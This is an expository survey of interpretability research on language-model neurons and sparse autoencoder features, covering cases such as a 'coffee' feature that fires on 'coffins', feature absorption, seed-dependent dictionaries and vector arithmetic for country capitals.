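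Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to find out what a neuron adds. The lens estimates how small changes at a layer affect the model's later output, and uses this to translate the neuron's fixed list of numbers into words. The estimate is an average over many text positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions add a lot of noise. Shone and Dunlap therefore also tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

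*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that steering models with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering with vectors from trained methods. Adding the vectors that correspond to the lens's words changes what the model does, so those words are not just labels for researchers.

However, the effect of a neuron's fixed output vector may depend on its strength and on what other neurons add, which a fixed translation into words would miss. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. He constructed these vectors deliberately, so they show that such effects are possible but not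 that ordinary neurons have them.

### Superposition in the residual stream

The revised view of neurons is compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer near its full capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression more because all the layers share it. If the neurons used superposition too, she argues, the features would interfere too much, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more capacity than the compression saved. She also cites a method for splitting a model into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

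Suppose one feature in the stream has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.1, 0.995), almost at right angles to it. Adding 5 units of the second feature gives (0.5, 4.975), which has a reading of 0.5 for the first feature even though that feature is absent. A later neuron can filter out this interference by responding only above a cut-off, but several such readings might add up to enough to activate the neuron when the first feature is absent.

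There is less reason to treat individual numbers in the stream as units than to treat MLP neurons that way. An MLP applies a function such as clipping to each neuron separately, which gives a reason to study neurons one at a time. The stream has no such function, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could mix all its numbers together, adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and have a model that behaves identically. A single number in the stream that responds to both cats and cars is therefore no evidence of disjunctive content.

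In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which appeared a few months before Linsefors's post, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) do not exempt the MLP neurons as she does. They treat them as polysemantic and hold that each activation contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. They agree with her about the residual stream, arguing that even with perfect features, passing everything through it would create connections between unrelated features.

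### Counting a neuron's meanings

Part of this dispute is about how to count concepts. One could list three things for the InceptionV1 neuron (cat faces, cat legs and car fronts) or two (cats and cars). Someone with words for taxis, vans and racing cars but none for cars in general might call the broad car neuron in Cammarata's small networks polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what one treats as a single concept, and Cammarata says the same of his percentages. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% also depends on which concepts they count as unrelated.

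The "John" neuron raises the same problem for effects. It has one content if it represents the word "John", but at least two if it represents what the word refers to, a Gospel author and a computer program. Training supports the first reading, because it rewards the model for predicting the next token, which is the same in both cases. On a theory that starts from the consumer, the neuron's content could be roughly "the next word is 'John'". Firing after "The second Gospel is named after" would then be an error, because the next word should be "Mark". On a theory like Neander's, which starts from what a state responds to, the content would instead involve the two kinds of text, and so look disjunctive.

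Researchers can count a neuron's modes without first deciding which concepts are related. If a neuron's responses to taxis and vans come from similar circuits and have similar effects, they belong to one mode, even though we have separate words for taxis and vans. Researchers still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to belong to one mode, and whether their inputs or outputs matter more. For example, the two uses of the "John" neuron could count as two modes if judged by their inputs but one if judged by their output.

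## A "coffee" feature that responds to "coffins"

If a layer stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder learns a long dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of those directions. Researchers then label each dictionary feature, usually by looking at the text that activates it most. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) describes a feature labelled "references to coffee" that also activates on the word "coffin".

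### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns a layer's activations *x* into a longer list of strengths, one for each dictionary feature. Most of the strengths are zero, so this list is called a sparse code. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results, which should give something close to *x*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used these formulas:

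- strength of feature *i*: *f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)
- rebuilt activations: *x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ
- loss: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The encoder reads along *e*ᵢ and the decoder writes along *d*ᵢ, while *b*ᵢ and *c* are learned offsets. Training adjusts all four to make the average loss small. The loss is the squared error in rebuilding the activations plus a penalty on the strengths, scaled by λ. The penalty discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once.

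For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), λ is 1 and *c* is zero. The decoder can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1), for a loss of 7, or from 5 units of (0.6, 0.8), for a loss of 5. Training therefore favours the single direction. If the activations are (3.1, 4), adding 0.1 units of (1, 0) to the 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) would make the result exact, for a loss of 5.1. Leaving it out gives a squared error of 0.01 and a total loss of 5.01, so the loss is lower when the autoencoder ignores the difference.

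The loss favors dictionary directions that help reconstruct activations with few active features, whether or not people have a concept that matches them.

### How features get their labels

After training, dictionary features have index numbers but no labels, though a person can label some of them by hand. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) did this for an aircraft classifier by looking at the 50 image patches that activated each feature most. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear, but also to the area around the engines.

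When a dictionary has thousands or millions of features, researchers usually show a language model some passages in which a feature fires and ask it to label the feature with a short description. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) notes that labels can also be based on which tokens the feature makes more or less likely. As with neurons, researchers score a label by having a model use it to predict the feature's activations.

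A label can score well even when it misdescribes the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) discusses a feature labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" that consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever". Passages containing "forever" are usually about lasting things, so they can't show whether the feature responds to the word or to the idea.

### Coffee, coffins and caskets

Ronge and colleagues tested whether Templeton and colleagues' results would hold for an open model. They used Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, and Llama Scope, a set of public dictionaries with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

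The researchers first found a feature that mostly fit its label. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired at "coffee" and "espresso", including in German and Japanese translations of the same passage, but not at "ristretto" or "crema". Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the model continued with coffee.

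The feature that fires on "coffins" is number 30028 in layer 29. In a passage about coffee shops and then coffins, it responded to both "coffee" and "coffins". Given the prompt "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", the model normally continued with "coffin". When the researchers steered against the feature with a coefficient of −20, the model wrote "casket" instead.

The feature might represent coffee and fire mistakenly at "coffins", or it might represent something else. The table shows which firings would be correct on each view if the feature fired at all four words.

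| Candidate content | "coffee" | "espresso" | "coffin" | "casket" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | correct | correct | error | error |
| the word "coffee" | correct | error | error | error |
| the letters "coff" | correct | error | correct | error |
| coffee or coffins | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Ronge and colleagues conclude that the feature refers to the token "coff", not to the concept of coffee or of a coffin. The steering result supports their conclusion over the reading "coffee or coffins", because steering removed the word "coffin" but left the same object in the story. It also counts somewhat against the reading that the feature means "coffee" and sometimes fires in error. If its firing at "coffin" were an error, it should push the model towards writing about coffee, just as the image classifier's firing at a fox led to the label "cat". Ronge and colleagues don't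 report any such effect.

One prompt is weak evidence, however, and −20 is a large change. Directions in the residual stream overlap, so subtracting a lot of a direction for coffee could also reduce the activation along a separate direction for coffins. Steering with several smaller coefficients, on prompts about both coffee and funerals, would help rule this out.

Ronge and colleagues hold that a feature representing a string of letters undermines the claim that dictionary features match human concepts. Such a feature is less of a problem for determinacy, because "the letters 'coff'" is as definite a content as "coffee". It is a more proximal content, since letters are close to what a language model receives as input.

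The study found other misleading labels. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" didn't fire on "coffee" alone, but did fire after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee" but behaved differently. The labelling method can sometimes produce a label that shows the problem, such as "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins" for a feature in layer 1.

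The researchers chose these cases by hand, so they don't show how common such errors are. They conclude that steering is fragile, and that safety work should prioritize reliably predicting and controlling a model's outputs over interpreting its internal states.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Spelling cannot explain the best-known dictionary feature, which fired at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024, and found this feature in the largest one. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

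When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. These texts and pictures share no string of letters, so the feature's content can't be the English name.

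The feature could still represent several things, such as the bridge itself, any mention or picture of it, or a broader topic that includes it. Its weak responses to other San Francisco landmarks would be errors if it represents the bridge, but might be correct if it represents the broader topic.

Whether a feature's firing can be an error depends on what kind of content the feature has. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", from propositions, such as that the bridge is large. Only propositions can be true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, if a feature represents only the concept of the bridge, its firing on a passage about Alcatraz is not a claim about that passage. The feature can be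 wrong about the passage only if its firing means something like "this text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge".

### What steering can show

Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, and it brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. Anthropic argued from such effects that the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world.

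This argument has some merit. The researchers had interpreted the features only from the inputs that activated them, and then steered the model on prompts where those features were inactive. The effects could have failed to match the labels, so the match is evidence that later layers use the feature for something related to the bridge.

However, amplifying a feature could make a model talk about the bridge whether the feature represents the bridge, mentions of it, or the prediction that its name comes next. The later layers also never received the feature at ten times its maximum during training, so their response may be weak evidence of how they normally use it, which is what matters on a theory like Millikan's.

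Steering can even appear to confirm a wrong label. When Ronge and colleagues increased the activation of a feature labelled as being about Morocco, the model changed its example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco. But the feature also activated on "morsel" and "morals", and when they increased its activation on the prompt "My day starts", the model began to repeat "morning".

A feature's effects can also differ from what it detects. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 that fires at the word "primary". When they strongly amplified it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Someone who judged the feature only by this effect would call it a school feature. Another feature made the model write about hair, although none of its strongest activations were on the hair-related words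 it promoted. Few features scored highly both for detecting particular tokens and for producing them.

Steering is more informative when the rival contents predict different effects. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired at many kinds of errors in computer code, but not at a spelling mistake in ordinary prose. When they raised its activation on correct code, the model reported an error. When they lowered it on code with a misspelled variable, the model gave the output that the correct code would have produced. A feature that represents the words of an error message could explain the first result, and perhaps part of the second. But with a slightly different prompt, lowering the activation made the model rewrite the code without the mistake, which is easier to explain if the feature represents the error itself. The researchers note that this result depended on the details of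 the prompt.

### Strong and weak activations

Labels usually describe a feature's strongest activations, which may be a small share of all its activations. Suppose a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" fires 1,000 times. Fifty firings have a strength of 10, and all of them are at mentions of the bridge. The other 950 have a strength of 0.5, and only 95 of those are at mentions of the bridge. The label is then right for every strong firing but for only 14.5% of all firings.

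Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of the real feature from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label well, and weak ones less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues from these ratings that the text at a typical activation is irrelevant to the bridge, and estimates by eye that the label fits fewer than 10% of activations. In a reply, a reader suggested weighting activations by strength, because removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. This would raise the figure in the example from 14.5% to 56%.

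Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations, and these have different implications for what the feature represents. If activation strength represents confidence, a weak activation for another bridge is a tentative mistake. If strength represents how closely a text is related to the Golden Gate Bridge, the same activation may be correct. If the activation comes from overlap with other directions, it is noise that a good account of the feature's content could treat as error. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low strengths.

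### Labels that change with the dataset

The strongest activations also depend on which texts the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied one neuron in BERT's last layer. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described events and began with dates. The sentences from novels that did so described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

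The researchers then examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in a random sample, without knowing which sets were random controls. The neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

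Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction differ from one collection to another. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the top ten often resemble one another even if the direction has no consistent meaning. People also tend to see patterns that aren't there.

These were neurons and random directions, but labeling a dictionary feature from its top examples carries the same risk. In a dataset that mentions coffee often and coffins rarely, "coffee" would look like a good label for a feature that responds to "coff".

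### Descriptions from inputs and outputs

Researchers can also describe a feature by its effect on a model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) calculated which tokens a feature's direction would promote if the model converted it straight into a prediction. They also increased the feature's activation to see which tokens became more likely. Descriptions based on inputs were usually better for predicting what would activate a feature, while those based on outputs were better for identifying text the model wrote when steered with the feature. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best.

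The inputs that activated one feature were about competition in business and finance, but its outputs were about war. Together, these suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description captures alone. The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features. The two were similar in 41% of cases and described different parts of a larger pattern in 23%. In another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and the remaining 13% had no clear relation.

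The two descriptions can differ because the encoder and decoder use separate directions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore treat a feature as a pair of directions, one that reads from the residual stream and one that writes to it. They found that in Llama 3.1 8B, early-layer features tend to detect input tokens, while late-layer features tend to predict output tokens.

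The coffee feature is in layer 29 of 32, so its main role may be to make words beginning with "coff" more likely. That would explain why steering against it replaced "coffin" with "casket". If so, then as with the "John" neuron, a theory that starts from the consumer would imply that the feature represents something about the next word, such as that it begins with "coff", while a theory like Neander's would imply that it represents something about the text so far. Deciding whether the feature represents coffee or letters therefore also requires choosing between these theories.

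## Two dictionaries learned from the same activations

A network's design fixes its neurons, but its dictionary features depend on how a researcher trains the sparse autoencoder. A setting called the seed determines the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Each learned about 32,000 features from the same activations of the small language model Pythia 160M, in the same order.

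The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. They chose the pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

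Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. It was greater for autoencoders that penalise total strength, like those described earlier, than for the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words.

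The seed affects only how the dictionary is trained, so changing it can't change what the language model represents. Either each dictionary is a partial list of the model's features, or some entries are not units of the model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a full list of the features the model uses.

### Larger dictionaries

If small dictionaries are partial lists, larger ones might complete them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down further).

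Researchers took features from a larger dictionary for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added them to a smaller one. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to make the rebuilt activations more accurate, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For instance, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and a dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. Other features duplicated ones already in the smaller dictionary, and adding them made the rebuilt activations less accurate unless the researchers removed the smaller dictionary's versions.

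Some of these duplicates came from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In an earlier study, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three, including one that responded to digits and one that responded to letters. Splitting is not necessarily a problem, because the broad and narrow features can both be easy to interpret.

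Larger dictionaries can also combine features that were separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square using "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination, so only one is active for each picture. The penalty on feature strengths favours the larger dictionary, although the smaller one can also describe every picture.

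Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder rewrote the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

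This is good evidence that features have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that they are nothing more than those parts. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

### A "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

Splitting can also leave gaps in the broad feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B in which feature 6510 seemed to represent words that start with S. It did not activate on "short", but feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. They call the effect feature absorption because the specific feature takes over some of the cases the general one would otherwise cover.

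The penalty on strengths explains why this happens. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for the word "short" is (0, 1). An ordinary S-word produces the activations (1, 0), while "short" produces (1, 1). Rebuilding (1, 1) from the two separate directions takes a strength of 1 for each, a total of 2. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it with a strength of 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature must then have a strength of 0 on "short", or the rebuilt activations would include the S direction twice. The encoder can achieve this by using the direction (1, −1) for the general feature, which gives a dot product of 1 for ordinary S-words and 0 for "short".

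Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case where a specific feature occurs only together with a general one. They also found it in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

Feature 6510 might represent "starts with S" and miss some cases, or it might represent "starts with S, except 'short'" and miss none. The second reading narrows the content so that no miss counts as an error, much as "cat, or fox in poor light" widened it so that no false alarm did. But the exception for "short" is less arbitrary than the addition of the fox, because we can predict from the penalty that the general feature will miss words that have features of their own. The standard used to train the autoencoder also doesn't count it as an error when feature 6510 fails to activate on "short", since feature 1085 supplies the missing S direction.

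However, the language model seems to use the "starts with S" direction for "short" as it does for other words. When Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for a word's first letter, deleting feature 1085 at "short" strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. Deleting only the part of the feature that did not lie along a probe's direction for "starts with S" had no significant effect.

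On a consumer-based theory, the direction in the model represents "starts with S" without exception. The exception comes from the encoder the researchers added, which determines when feature 6510 fires. Someone using a similar feature to detect deception could miss every kind of deception that had its own feature, even if the model represented them all as deceptive.

### The same plane with different axes

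Dictionaries trained from different seeds may sometimes differ because they describe the same thing in different ways. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature in one dictionary reappeared in the others. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training, the unstable share levelled off near 8%.

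The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions, and their descriptions were more often about fragments of words. But their directions occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. A subspace, such as a plane, contains all the directions that can be made by mixing a given set of directions.

A stable plane doesn't determine which directions in it are the features. Suppose a layer stores the time of year as a position on a circle of radius 5. One dictionary has four features along the axes, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Another has the same four turned by about 53 degrees, to (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

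| Time of year | Activations | Strengths in the first dictionary | Strengths in the turned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| start of January | (5, 0) | 5 of (1, 0) | 3 of (0.6, 0.8) and 4 of (0.8, −0.6) |
| late February | (3, 4) | 3 of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1) | 5 of (0.6, 0.8) |
| start of April | (0, 5) | 5 of (0, 1) | 4 of (0.6, 0.8) and 3 of (−0.8, 0.6) |
| late May | (−4, 3) | 3 of (0, 1) and 4 of (−1, 0) | 5 of (−0.8, 0.6) |

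Both dictionaries rebuild all four positions exactly, and the strengths add up to 24 in each. If the dates are spread evenly round the circle, rotating the axes doesn't change the average loss, so which dictionary training produces depends on the random seed. A researcher would label the features in one "New Year" and "early April", and those in the other "late February" and "late May", but neither set of labels is more accurate. The plane could still determinately represent the time of year, with each position in it standing for a date.

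A dictionary with all eight directions would do better than either, with a total strength of 20. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that standard training generally favours such extra directions. This pushes larger dictionaries to divide a plane ever more finely, whether or not any of the divisions is special to the network. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) extends the argument to curved shapes, which features can cover in several equally good ways.

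Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial activations made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Training runs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation is therefore enough to cause instability, though they don't claim it accounts for all of it. In GPT-2 the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. So different runs agree on a region much larger than a plane, which is weaker agreement than the example suggests.

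Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features with many close neighbours were more likely to reappear. They had expected these features to be the least stable, as one might if rotation were the main cause. They tried to predict which features would reappear using six measurements from a single run. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the six together scored 0.869. A feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours scored 0.816 alone, while how often it fired scored only 0.610.

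Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features fired, to check whether a crowded region just makes it easy to find some direction that passes the 0.7 cut-off. The best matches fired on largely the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the correlation for the second-best matches was close to zero. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run has to represent. Rotation may still explain why many features fail to reappear, but closeness to other features evidently isn't the cause.

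### Plausible features from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time reported activity related to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

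In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same average and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and scored automated descriptions of the features in the usual way. In many cases, especially for larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared.

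A possible reason is that a random network still responds consistently to the word "coffee", so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. But the features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something of interest in a trained model.

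A "coffee" feature in a random network carries information about the word, which is enough for it to represent the word under the minimal notion of representation. Under a theory of function, the feature has no content, because no training has selected the response or given later layers a use for it. A score for how well a description predicts firing can't be used to determine whether a feature has a function or only carries information.

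The obvious control is to repeat the whole analysis on a random network and report how much better the trained network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends randomising a single block of layers, randomly rotating the activations, shuffling the labels and using partly trained versions of the network. Each control rules out a different explanation. For example, if a feature is just as clear when only the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that tokens start with) come from the trained model, the later layers did not have to learn it. Twenty random versions are enough for a standard statistical test. Several of these controls don't require retraining the model.

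It also helps to check whether a feature reappears when the dictionary is trained with other seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, though the feature descriptions could still score highly. Stability is therefore some evidence that a feature reflects more than the method used to find it.

Average scores can also hide the worst features in a dictionary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that most evaluations count every feature equally, although a few features contribute much more activation than the others. In the dictionaries they examined, the ten features that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. The features that contributed most were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to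 duplicate one another.

Rare features pose a different problem because a random sample of text might not activate them. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds only to Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. If the sample contained neither, a description that mentioned only Socrates would pass the test. They propose giving more weight to the features that contribute most, and checking descriptions against texts that activate the feature to different degrees.

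### The case for true units

Much of this research began with the hope of listing every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose note that such a list might let researchers check, for example, that a model will never lie, but only if there is one objective way to divide the model into features. The strongest version of this idea is the strong feature hypothesis, that a network computes entirely with features stored as directions, each with a single meaning people can understand.

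Critics doubt that the world divides into simple concepts as this requires, for the same reason that a neuron's meanings are hard to count. Some states may also have no meaning that a text-based label could capture. A program that repeats a step five times needs to keep count, but the count need not correspond to anything in its input or output. A system can also act on knowledge that no single state represents. A chess program might choose a move because it scored well in a search through thousands of positions, even though no state represents that reason.

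A defender can accept that present dictionaries are unreliable and still expect better methods to converge on the true units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize this reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's activations are always an exact sum of at most *K* "atomic" features from a long list, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any other exact dictionary of the same general kind must use at least as many features per input. If it is also shorter than the true list, it must use at least 2*K* features for some inputs.

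One example is someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person wants to describe a tree on its own, which takes that word plus another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient once the combinations vary.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature will recover the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into lists of numbers. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to about 131,000 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Some broad features disappeared as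 dictionaries grew and then came back in still larger ones, as the theory predicts for features that had split.

These results are the best evidence so far that some features do not depend on the choice of dictionary. They fit the finding in GPT-2 that stable features fired more than twice as often as unstable ones, since common features should be the easiest to recover. But the proof of uniqueness requires that no small group of directions can cancel out, so it doesn't apply to the circle for the time of year, where (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel. A model could have atomic features for some things and planes without preferred axes for others.

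Even a unique dictionary would settle only which vehicles there are, not what they represent.

### Units as choices of scale

The other reply is that there is no single correct list. A map of a country shows a city as a dot, and a street map shows the city's roads. Neither map is mistaken, and which is better depends on whether someone is planning a flight or a walk. Leask and colleagues take a similar view of dictionaries and advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task. Zhang and Wang likewise judge whether a feature has one meaning only after fixing how finely to divide concepts.

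Some dictionaries are still better than others. For example, a dictionary may have a "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on "short". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that once researchers have specified what they want to explain, what form the explanation may take and how to measure its accuracy, which explanation is best is objective. It says they should report all the best explanations if several do equally well. It adds that people who believe in one true description should meet the same requirements, because they need evidence that singles it out.

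The comparison with maps is limited, because readers choose a map to suit their purposes, while the later layers of a network use its activations in the same way whatever a researcher wants to know. If content depends on that use, the relevant units are the ones those layers respond to, and a researcher can be wrong about them. Suppose the later layers respond to the time-of-year plane along two directions, one separating summer from winter and the other spring from autumn. Those directions would then be better candidates for units than any others in the plane, even if no dictionary contained them. If the later layers instead respond equally to many directions in the plane, the plane may be the smallest unit with its own content.

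## The capital-city vector in a model trained on text

A state in a language model might represent a word or the thing the word names. The feature that fired on both "coffee" and "coffins" might have represented a string of letters rather than anything the words name. A vector for capital cities might represent how people write about capitals rather than the cities themselves. It isn't obvious how any state in a model trained only on text could be about Warsaw and not just about the word "Warsaw".

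### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes a method that learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word from the text around it. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gave roughly the vector for "Rome".

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a similar step inside GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model that OpenAI trained only to predict text. They gave the model a question and answer about the capital of France, then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they converted the residual stream into a prediction of the next word, which the model normally does only at the end. For several layers the top prediction was "Poland". At layer 19 it switched to "Warsaw" because that layer's MLP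 added a vector to the stream.

Suppose the stream held only two numbers, (2, 1) for "Poland" and (2, 5) for "Warsaw". The vector from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is (0, 4). If "China" is (7, 1) and "Beijing" is (7, 5), the same vector also leads from "China" to "Beijing". It fails for any country whose capital the model has stored somewhere else, as it would for China if "Beijing" were at (6, 3).

Merullo and colleagues tested the real vector on other countries, using prompts that gave no hint about capitals. The nonsense text "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free" makes the model predict "China". When they replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers with the vector from the Poland question, the model predicted "Beijing" instead. They repeated this for other countries, and with vectors for capitalising a word and putting a verb in the past tense.

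| Vector | Right answer became the top prediction | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| lower case to upper case | 53.5% | about 4% |
| present tense to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The right capital often rose in the model's ranking without reaching first place. On average it moved from about tenth place to third, and for American states from about seventeenth to fourth. When the vector failed, the top prediction was usually still the country, but sometimes it was an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had never firmly learned the capitals of rarely mentioned countries.

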